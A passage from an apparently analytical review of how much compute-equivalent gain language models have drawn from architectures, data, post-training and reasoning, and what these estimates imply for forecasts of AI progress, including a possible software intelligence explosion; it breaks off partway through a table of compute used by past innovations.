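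Both models in this comparison have the same number of parameters, but the dense model uses all of them on every token, while the mixture-of-experts model uses only some. The mixture-of-experts model therefore spends less compute per token and can process more tokens for the same total compute, roughly five times as many when 20 per cent of its parameters are active. The researchers trained it on the same text repeatedly so that it would not see more distinct text than the dense model.

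The mixture-of-experts models still performed better when the share of active parameters was right, and about 20 per cent was best for both sizes. Tian and colleagues found that fewer active experts were always better, but the two results don't conflict. They compared models at the same compute per token, so a lower activation ratio meant a larger model. Li and colleagues fixed the total size, so a lower share meant that less of the model worked on each token, and at some point extra tokens no longer made up for that.

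Gundlach and colleagues cite this study as evidence for a small gain, saying it shows that mixture-of-experts models approach dense performance with about twice the compute. But in the current paper, the best mixture-of-experts models outperform dense models at equal compute. That implies a gain above 1 even without extra memory, though Li and colleagues report it as lower loss, not as a compute multiplier.

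The advantage of mixture-of-experts can even disappear if a study trains every model on the same number of tokens regardless of size. Clark and colleagues did this in 2022, with 130 billion tokens per model, and predicted that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models at large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to undertraining. In their account, a fixed amount of text becomes too little for both designs as models grow, and the shortage hurts mixture-of-experts models more.

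| Study | What it keeps equal | What it allows to vary | Result for mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Training tokens | Model size | Advantage disappears in large models |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Loss | Total parameters and tokens | Gain of about 20 at 10^20 FLOP |
| Tian and colleagues | Loss, and tokens in the final test | Total parameters | Gain of about 7 at 10^22 FLOP |
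| Li and colleagues | Total parameters, compute and distinct text | Passes through the text | Lower loss with about 20 per cent active |

A compute-equivalent gain is defined by equal performance, so only the second and third rows measure it. For a large developer with enough memory, a gain of 5 to 7 at around 10^22 FLOP looks like the best current estimate, because it is the only one backed by a direct test near that budget. It still rests on one company's data and a single pair of large models. Using Krajewski and colleagues' gain of 21 instead would raise the 3,360-fold total to about 35,000, more than the 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain.

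### Testing a change before a large run

Tian and colleagues' work also shows how developers decide whether to try a change in a large training run. They test it on a series of increasingly large models, sometimes called a scaling ladder, then fit curves to the results and extrapolate to the size they want to build.

They first searched for the best learning rates and batch sizes at budgets from 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and fitted a power law to each. To check the laws, they fitted them using only budgets up to 10^20 FLOP and confirmed that the predicted settings worked at 3 × 10^20. At large budgets, mixture-of-experts models needed bigger batches than dense ones, because each expert learns from only part of every batch. A developer who reused the dense model's settings would therefore have underestimated the gain from mixture-of-experts.

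Next they worked out how to split compute between model size and training tokens, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. They then varied the design one feature at a time. They fitted the formula for the gain to gains below 6 and tested it on the larger ones. Finally, they trained Ling-mini-beta as a pilot for the larger Ling 2.0 models.

Changing one feature at a time keeps the number of runs manageable, but it assumes that the features don't affect one another much. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations give some reason to take it seriously, since the combined gain wasn't the product of the separate gains.

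Outsiders can check only part of such a result. Tian and colleagues trained on their company's internal text, so another laboratory can't repeat the runs exactly. Li and colleagues have released their trained models, which anyone can test on new text, but their training data is also internal. Readers also can't know how many changes a company tried and dropped, or how much effort it put into tuning the older design.

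Companies never publish most of the multipliers they find. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", which are often small (about 1.2), sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. Twelve improvements of 1.2 would multiply to about 9 if they were independent. But Amodei doesn't name the changes in that passage or give the budgets and baselines behind the figures, so outsiders can't tell how many of them still help in a large model or in combination.

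### Optimizers and attention

Muon is an optimizer that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, while AdamW scales the step for each parameter separately. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, used a modified version of it. People often repeat the claim that Muon is worth a factor of about 2 in compute, but they often give no measurement to support it, as in an online discussion of the work by Gundlach and colleagues.

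The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, helped make the Muon optimizer popular. Contestants try to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in as little time as possible. The contest uses only this one small model size, so a record doesn't show whether an optimizer's gain would hold in a model a thousand times larger. The times also combine savings in FLOP with gains from faster code.

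Answering that question requires retuning both optimizers at each size and comparing the curves. Gundlach and colleagues made such a comparison between AdamW and SGD and found that AdamW's gain was roughly scale-invariant, but their SGD runs were less stable and the SGD curve bent slightly at the start. The models were also small, so this is weak evidence about AdamW and SGD in large models and no evidence about Muon.

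Olmo Hybrid's gain of about 1.5 is still the best public figure from a developer for changes to attention. Many other changes, such as multi-query attention, mainly save memory. Multi-query attention lowered quality somewhat, but later designs, like the multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek's models, recovered most of the loss while keeping memory use low.

### Is everything since 2018 worth only a factor of ten?

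Byrnes (2026) tries to add up these changes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have brought less than a tenfold gain over a Transformer with well-chosen settings, or about 30 per cent a year. He includes Chinchilla's better split of compute in those settings, and his estimate leaves out long-context methods, faster code, better data and reasoning training. Byrnes writes about AI safety and says he has never trained language models.

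He bases his estimate on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, but raises their factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts to 3 to allow for refinements in DeepSeek's version. He includes a factor of less than 1.5 for smaller changes, including rotary positions and SwiGLU, and guesses another factor of 2 for everything Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Multiplied together, these come to about 9. He estimated a total of 3 to 5 in an earlier version of the essay, but raised it after readers pointed out missing improvements.

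The estimate depends heavily on the gain assumed for mixture-of-experts. If that gain is 7, the same calculation gives 21. The estimate also doesn't specify a compute budget, although Byrnes accepts that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. If the gain from mixture-of-experts grows too, "ten times since 2018" can be true only at some budgets.

Byrnes contrasts his figure with Amodei's guess that progress now runs at about fourfold a year, which would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's rate includes some double counting. Suppose a company's utilisation falls from 60 to 40 per cent when it buys more chips, and its engineers then bring it back to 60. They might record a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who had already counted the extra chips at 60 per cent utilisation would be counting that gain twice. Commenters on the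 essay object that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be much faster than the rate in 2020.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from faster code and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, and doubling the one for learning methods while halving the one for data would fit just as well.

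The most detailed reply argues that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. It lists many from DeepSeek and Kimi models, including new ways to balance load between experts and training a model to predict several tokens at once. The list shows that Byrnes's factor of 2 for untested changes is a guess, but doesn't provide a better estimate. Some of the listed changes prevent failed runs or save memory, and only Muon is listed with a multiplier.

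The same reply points out that Gopher, a 2021 model, matched two 2023 model families on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The reply's author takes this as a sign of unpublished improvements in method. Byrnes answers that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the result equally well.

A researcher on the Gundlach study also replied that Muon, multi-head latent attention and long-context methods are important but fall outside the study, whose coverage ends in 2023. The study therefore can't support a low estimate for the years since then, and any such estimate has to rest on Byrnes's own guesses.

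Byrnes had allowed for minor inaccuracies in the study, but another commenter thinks they could be large, because the experiments may have been too small to detect the benefits. For example, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a mixture-of-experts design with fairly coarse experts (a granularity of 2 and an activation ratio of 3.1 per cent) a gain of 1.04 times at 10^15 FLOP, roughly the scale of the ablations, and 5.3 times at 10^22 FLOP. The first figure is only a rough guide, because it extends the formula a thousandfold below the budgets used to fit it. But a researcher who saw a 4 per cent gain in a small test would have had little reason to try the design in a large model.

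## Whether lower loss means greater capability

Most of the gains so far are measured by comparing how much compute two methods need to reach the same loss. People who use AI models care more about what the models can do, such as answering questions or writing programs. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, measure this more directly, and they can give very different multipliers from those based on loss.

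### What equal loss guarantees

Two losses are comparable only if both models predict the same text, cut into the same tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens leaves the model fewer of them to predict, but each one is harder. Researchers can correct for this by converting the loss to bits per byte of text:

bits per byte = loss / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Suppose model A has a loss of 3.0 nats per token and tokens averaging 4.5 bytes, while model B has a loss of 2.8 nats per token and tokens averaging 4 bytes. A's loss is 0.96 bits per byte and B's is 1.01, so A predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. A's tokenizer also saves compute because it splits the same text into 11 per cent fewer tokens. Gundlach and colleagues left their estimate for better tokenizers out of their total because they considered it too uncertain.

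No such conversion exists for training text. A model trained on encyclopaedia articles will be good at predicting them, so the choice of test text partly determines which training text looks best.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined how loss on general text relates to performance on tasks. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. For each one, they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two followed a curve:

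L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

K and κ are fitted constants, and the two E terms are the lowest losses models can reach after training on a given text. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, and removing duplicate documents from one collection moved it slightly. Replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a state-space model, barely moved it. The tokenizer made a small difference, while model size, context length and optimizer made almost none.

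Two models trained on the same text that reach the same loss should therefore do about equally well on these tasks, even if their architectures differ. This supports using loss to compare an LSTM with a Transformer. But the study didn't include an LSTM, and its questions were too short to reveal the trouble that networks with a fixed-size state have recalling details from long texts.

A lower loss also doesn't always bring a noticeable gain in ability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Mamba's loss on the correct answers followed the curve as closely as it did on other tests, yet its accuracy never rose above chance. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that, for models trained on chemical notation instead of English, loss fell steadily as model size and data grew but in some settings did not predict results on downstream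 tasks.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

An experiment from September 2026 used benchmarks to separate the gains due to better models from those due to better data. It used one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in their optimizers, position encodings, normalization, activation functions and initial settings. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb. To build UltraFineWeb, a program filtered a far larger body of web text for pages it predicted would improve a model.

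The researchers trained models on different combinations of recipes and text collections, using the same tokenizer and compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several splits between parameters and tokens and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection. They then scored the models on OLMES, ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions.

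The multipliers come from curves of score against compute. Each one is the compute the older method used to reach a score, divided by the smallest budget at which the newer method reached the same score. For example, if reaching a score takes 10^19 FLOP with the 2019 data and 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP with the 2025 data, the gain is a factor of 12.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
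| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51× |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57× |

The gain of 15, which follows from the yearly rate, is much lower than the 44 that the two separate gains would give if multiplied. The researchers nevertheless describe the two effects as mostly independent. They scored every pairing of the seven recipes and seven collections at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and a fixed contribution from each recipe plus a fixed contribution from each collection explained 88 per cent of the variance.

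If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 baseline, a developer who adopts the 2025 data first gains a factor of 12 from it and then only 1.25 from the 2025 recipe. A developer who adopts the recipe first gains 3.7 from it and then 4 from the data. The geometric mean over the two orders is about 7 for data and 2.1 for the recipe. Data still contributes more, but the gains of 12 and 3.7 can't both count in full. One possible reason is that the model with both improvements reaches the target score with less than 10^18 FLOP, and each improvement may be worth less at that scale.

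The gain from newer recipes is also sensitive to tuning. The researchers mainly tuned the peak learning rate, which they tested at three model sizes and two ratios of tokens to parameters before fitting a formula to the results. For OLMo-2, they used its developers' published settings for small models. They expect the gains to be more uncertain than their error bars indicate.

The choice of benchmark affects the data side even more. Models trained on The Pile, a later collection with 22 sources that include research papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with OLMES questions, but a programming test could have reversed the order. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2 on the benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP but had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu. The researchers suspect that noise in the benchmark scores explains the mismatch.

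This experiment can't measure the value of the Transformer, because its oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer. It compares six years of better data with six years of refinements to the same basic design. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that, to match the loss of an LSTM trained with 10^19 FLOP, a modern Transformer needs about 50 times less compute. If that gain carried over to benchmarks, an experiment that began with an LSTM could have found a larger gain from models than from data, although its starting data would also have been older.

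The researchers think model changes since 2019 mainly helped by making larger compute budgets usable. As models, texts and computer clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and runs take too long. Mixture-of-experts, sparse attention, FlashAttention and better placement of normalization all helped with these problems, few of which arise in a run of 10^19 FLOP.

### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

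Forecasters often credit better algorithms with all the AI progress that more compute doesn't explain. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that much of this remainder comes from better data. Epoch AI's newsletter calls his argument the best one for that position.

Early language models learned mostly from lightly curated web pages. Newer ones learn from heavily processed and often synthetic text, which developers tailor to the tasks they want the models to do well. Qwen3, for example, has almost the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Developers also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and practice environments for their models.

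Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, gives a rough idea. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capability of BERT, the model it learned from, with 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. That is a gain of about 33-fold if we exclude the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have been made.

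Epoch AI doubts that data can explain all of the progress, because some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very fast improvement. But it also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms whose gains depend on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues' total leaves only a factor of 6.5 of Ho and colleagues' estimate unexplained, but data may have contributed more than that to capability, because both studies measure loss, which may hardly reflect the benefits of better data. Fogelson, who co-wrote the Gundlach study, replied in an online discussion that it doesn't claim data must fill the gap, and certainly doesn't claim data explains improvements in capability more broadly. The study's estimate from the literature, a factor of at most 3 for data, therefore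 doesn't contradict the factor of 12 from the 2026 experiment.

It is harder to tell how much of a gain from data reflects general ability. A developer who adds thousands of practice questions in the style of a benchmark will raise the score, and with it the compute-equivalent gain, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Epoch AI thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent. Benchmarks also saturate once models answer nearly every question correctly. Further improvements then barely change the score, so few benchmarks can track progress over a decade.

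### Does filtering still help at larger budgets?

Filtering raises the average quality of the training text but leaves less of it. This helps small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. But a developer with a lot of compute may run out of good text and have to train on the same text repeatedly.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They compared the whole sample with what was left after each of five filters, which kept from half the tokens down to 2.1 per cent, or about 14 million. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters, often with many passes through the same text, and measured their average loss on three other collections.

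The unfiltered sample gave the worst loss with little compute, but models of 330 million parameters or more did best on it with enough training. Nothing suggested that the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, would ever do better without most of the filters.

Large models learned something even from scrambled text. When Mohri and colleagues added other web documents to the training data with the words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model eventually beat the same model trained without them, unless the scrambled text was eight times as large as the original sample. Scrambled text still shows which words occur together. The researchers suggest that a large model can keep bad text from interfering with what it learns from good text, while a small one lacks the capacity to do so.

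These results support the view that filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, but only for a fixed stock of text. As the sample grew, the compute needed to make up for not filtering grew faster than the sample did. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through 670 million unfiltered tokens to beat the version trained on text filtered with RefinedWeb, one of the stricter filters. With 10 billion tokens it needed about ten passes, so a sample 15 times as large required about 150 times as much training.

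Extending this trend to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl puts the crossing near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest pre-training budget that Mohri and colleagues cite. With four passes through the text, 10^30 FLOP would be enough to train a model with about 170 trillion parameters, while their largest model had 7 billion. The extrapolation is too long to predict reliably when filtering will end. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when compute is scarce.

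Experiments closer to ordinary practice still find a benefit from filtering. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens had better results on eight common tasks when a filter selected the data than when it was selected at random from the same web collections.

The 12-fold gain from data could therefore shrink at larger budgets, but no experiment shows how quickly. Mohri and colleagues don't provide a correction, because they compare filtered with unfiltered text, while OpenWebText and UltraFineWeb are both filtered. UltraFineWeb is also much larger. A developer with a big budget would quickly run out of OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens, so UltraFineWeb could become more valuable with scale.

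### Gains from post-training

Benchmarks can also measure improvements that developers make after the main training run. Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose. They looked for published cases where a small improved model beat a larger model without the improvement, and ran no experiments of their own.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. This extra training took about 0.1 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that learning to use tools improved results on these tests as much as multiplying the training compute by more than 20. On other questions the gain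 was equivalent to more than 7 times the compute, and on translation there was no significant gain, even though one of the tools was a translator.

In another case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the one most likely to be right. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that Davidson and colleagues estimate took 26 times as much compute to train. Training the verifier took about 0.05 per cent of the original training compute, but each answer takes about 200 times as much compute as a single attempt.

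A method's gain can vary so much between tests that an average would mean little. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 when people judged how well it followed them. On some other tests the gain was above 130, and on many there was none. Davidson and colleagues call the highest figure overly optimistic because the extra training directly targeted people's preferences. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up to their work, lists its reliance on an ill-defined "average task" among its serious limitations.

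A huge gain can also mean that the older method barely improves with more compute, as when an LSTM's loss has nearly levelled off. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of Minerva, a model specialised in mathematics, they got a gain of 1.2 million on one test, which they considered implausible.

### Reasoning models and the cost of each answer

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers improve this reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates the gain from reasoning models.

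One study fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's ordinary models. To estimate a reasoning model's gain, it took the compute at which the curve reached that model's score and divided it by the compute of the model's probable base model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning models showed little or no improvement at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, and about 10 per cent of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain.

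Ho and Berg write that this is plausibly a larger gain than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That holds if the Transformer is worth a factor of 7 to 10, as Ho and colleagues estimated, but not if it is worth a factor of 77 at 2017 budgets or more at later ones. The comparison is also between a gain measured in benchmark scores and one measured in loss. More recent data suggest that reasoning helps across many tests. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Developers may have put less effort into models without reasoning over that period, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

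Reasoning also takes more compute per answer. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens as without it. Ho and Berg attributed about half the gain to the extra training and half to the longer answers. But even without extended thinking, the model's answers were two to three times as long as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it was probably built from. The half they attributed to training therefore includes some of the benefit of longer answers.

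In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord plotted scores against answer length to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. He estimated what the reasoning model would score if its answers were as short as the older model's. He attributed the improvement over the older model at that length to training, and the rest to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Rise at equal length (percentage points) | Further rise from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
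|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The training still matters, because it teaches the model to use longer reasoning well. But developers pay for training once, and for the longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Ord's analysis covers only one pair of models, and the assumption that one was developed from the other is unconfirmed.

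A simple calculation shows why a gain in training compute isn't enough to compare such methods. Suppose a model takes T FLOP to train and q FLOP per answer, and reasoning gives a gain of 10 but makes answers ten times as long. The alternative is to train a larger model with 10T. If the extra compute goes equally into parameters and tokens, this model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each answer takes 3.2q. After n answers, the totals are

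reasoning model: T + 10nq

larger model: 10T + 3.2nq

The reasoning model needs less total compute only while nq is below about 1.3T. Ord notes that major AI companies were already starting to use more compute to serve their models than to train them, so a popular model could easily pass that point. But the larger model may not be feasible, since Ho and Berg point out that there isn't enough text for a pre-training run many times larger than today's biggest.

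A better architecture usually reduces the compute needed to run a model. If a new design reaches the old loss with a tenth of the training compute, the model can also be about 3.2 times smaller, so each answer takes about a third as much compute. A tenfold gain from other sources can instead come with answers that take ten times as much.

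## What the estimates mean for forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on effective compute, with a software multiplier that covers better data as well as better algorithms. Forecasters usually assume that this multiplier grows at a fixed yearly rate:

effective compute in year t = C(t) · s^t

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the cumulative gain from software. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has among notable models, a threefold yearly software gain raises effective compute about 280,000-fold in five years. A tenfold yearly gain raises it about 116 million-fold.

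Estimates of software progress can shift forecast dates a lot. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model originally gave a median date of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do what people can. Epoch AI cites an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that this date may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

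The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which uses the loss of models up to 2023, corresponds to a software gain of about 3x a year. Newer estimates mostly use benchmark scores, and most are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then relate capability to training compute C:

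capability = k·ln C + b

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The average estimate of k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

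The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a yearly gain of 20. The gain is higher when k is lower because, if compute adds less capability, more of the improvement must come from software. Fitting k to all models with known compute gives a yearly gain of only 2.7, but this is probably too low because the fit attributes some of the improvement from better methods to compute.

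*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a gain of about 3.5 a year. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Time horizon rose with compute at about the same rate in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, although the two use different algorithms. That is consistent with scale-invariant progress. But both families are Transformers, so the result doesn't rule out a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs.

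The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Scher measured capability by scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, Scher picked out every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. The estimated fall is 16-fold a year at the median threshold and 57-fold a year as a weighted average across thresholds.

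Estimates for individual thresholds range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. When Scher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer summary.

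Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. Once one model has reached a capability, later developers can train on its outputs, and they know the capability is achievable. Many recent models also use more compute on each answer, which training compute doesn't include. Prices suggest slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Scher, found that the cost of a given benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they put the algorithmic gain at about 3-fold a year.

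Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would match the index score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about a twentieth of its training compute. A critic of the method predicted about a thirteenth, a fairly similar outcome given how much they disagreed about the evidence. The date has passed, but a fair check would need scores on the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

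Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, guesses that software improves about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, but admits the guess might change from one day to the next. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho attributes much of that difference to better data and gains that depend on scale.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
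|---|---|---|
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5 | – |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, all models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Scher, median threshold | 16 | – |
| Scher, overall judgement for catching up | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho, personal guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The last two ranges are 80 per cent intervals that reflect personal judgement. They are not directly comparable with the others, which come from statistical fits.

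### What happens when compute stops growing

Ho, Denain and colleagues find that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and their formula attributes about 0.3 of those units to software. Taken literally, this means that more than half of the progress would continue if budgets stopped growing. But the formula uses the same k for every model, so it assumes that gains don't depend on scale, and the researchers say they lack the data to test this assumption.

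Suppose instead that part of the software gain comes from the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, this advantage grows with compute C as C^0.328, or about 1.6-fold a year when compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. If a forecaster measures a total software gain of 3-fold a year, only 3/1.6, or about 1.9-fold, would come from improvements that don't need larger budgets.

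| Yearly growth in budgets | Effective compute growth with a fixed software rate | Effective compute growth with partly scale-dependent software |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 12.3× | 12.3× |
| 2× | 6× | 4.7× |
| None | 3× | 1.9× |

The two forecasts agree as long as budgets keep growing at the old rate, so it is hard to tell them apart using data from such a period. If budgets instead stay constant for five years, one forecast predicts a 243-fold increase in effective compute and the other about 24-fold.

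In Forethought's commentary, Tillman makes a similar comparison with figures from an early version of the Gundlach study. Efficiency rises 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155-fold if compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens efficiency's doubling time from about 7 months to about 13.

Gundlach and colleagues have since revised their figures, but this comparison barely changes. The current fitted lines give roughly 8,500-fold and 160-fold, and over eight years the doubling times are still about 7 and 13 months. The starting date matters more. Epoch AI gets 2.23-fold a year for the early version by spreading the same total over about twelve years, because the LSTM baseline represents methods available in 2012. Over that period, the doubling times would be about 10 and 20 months.

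A 13-month doubling time also makes progress look steadier than it was. At 10^18 FLOP, the switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of about 62 in the 160-fold gain. The remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to one doubling about every six years. Progress at constant compute therefore came from one very large improvement and a few small ones, which are a poor basis for a yearly rate.

These figures leave out most gains from data and post-training. Tillman expects the gain from reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, because a model that never solves a problem gives the training process no success to reinforce. No published experiment has measured how this gain changes with compute.

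### Could automated research speed up progress on a fixed budget?

If AI systems take over AI research, better software could make them better researchers or let more of them run, and they would then improve the software further. Some people expect this feedback loop to accelerate even without more chips, and they call the result a software intelligence explosion.

Models of the process often use a single number r, the returns to research. If R is the cumulative research effort, software efficiency is proportional to R^r. On a fixed stock of chips, the amount of AI research done each year is roughly proportional to software efficiency, so

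dR/dt ∝ R^r

The time needed to double R is then proportional to R^(1−r), so each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1.

According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1, and they are based on software improving 3-fold a year. Ho's guess of 10-fold would multiply them by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, because r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. But growth in training budgets may have produced part of that progress. Tillman's figures suggest that holding compute constant cuts the growth rate of software by about half, which would halve r. The two corrections almost cancel, but only if gains from data and post-training depend on scale as much as gains in loss do.

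Ho argues that existing models of an intelligence explosion leave out this bottleneck. They include research effort, and sometimes the compute for experiments, but not the gains from using known methods in larger training runs. Experiments can also be a bottleneck, and Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones.

Ho also sees ways round the bottleneck. Automated researchers might discover a method with a much steeper scaling curve, or many smaller improvements that work at any scale. They might also build better training data and practice environments. Ho suspects such discoveries are hard, since people would otherwise have made them already, but doesn't rule them out. Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude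 in a year.

Tillman points out that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Methods that help only above 10^25 FLOP were useless until developers had that much compute. Researchers have had years to search for methods that work at 10^18 FLOP, but far less time to do so at the current frontier. An automated research effort that starts at the frontier might find many improvements that nobody could have tested a few years earlier.

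The bottleneck argument is strong for methods that developers already use. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM won't grow further if compute budgets don't. The argument is much weaker for methods that nobody has found yet. Slow progress at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence about how quickly an AI workforce would find improvements at 10^26 FLOP, where even the present rate of progress at constant compute is unknown.

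If software progress accelerated, benchmark scores might show it. In simulations with moderate noise, a method by Ho, Denain and colleagues detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations without any acceleration. Applied to real data, the method indicates that the pace of progress nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, several months before the first reasoning models.

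### How much compute past discoveries needed

A shortage of compute could slow progress by limiting the gains from known methods and by making new ones harder to discover. Barnett, also at MIRI, studied the effect on discovery in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The study lists 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, adds up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

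| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Rotary positions | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
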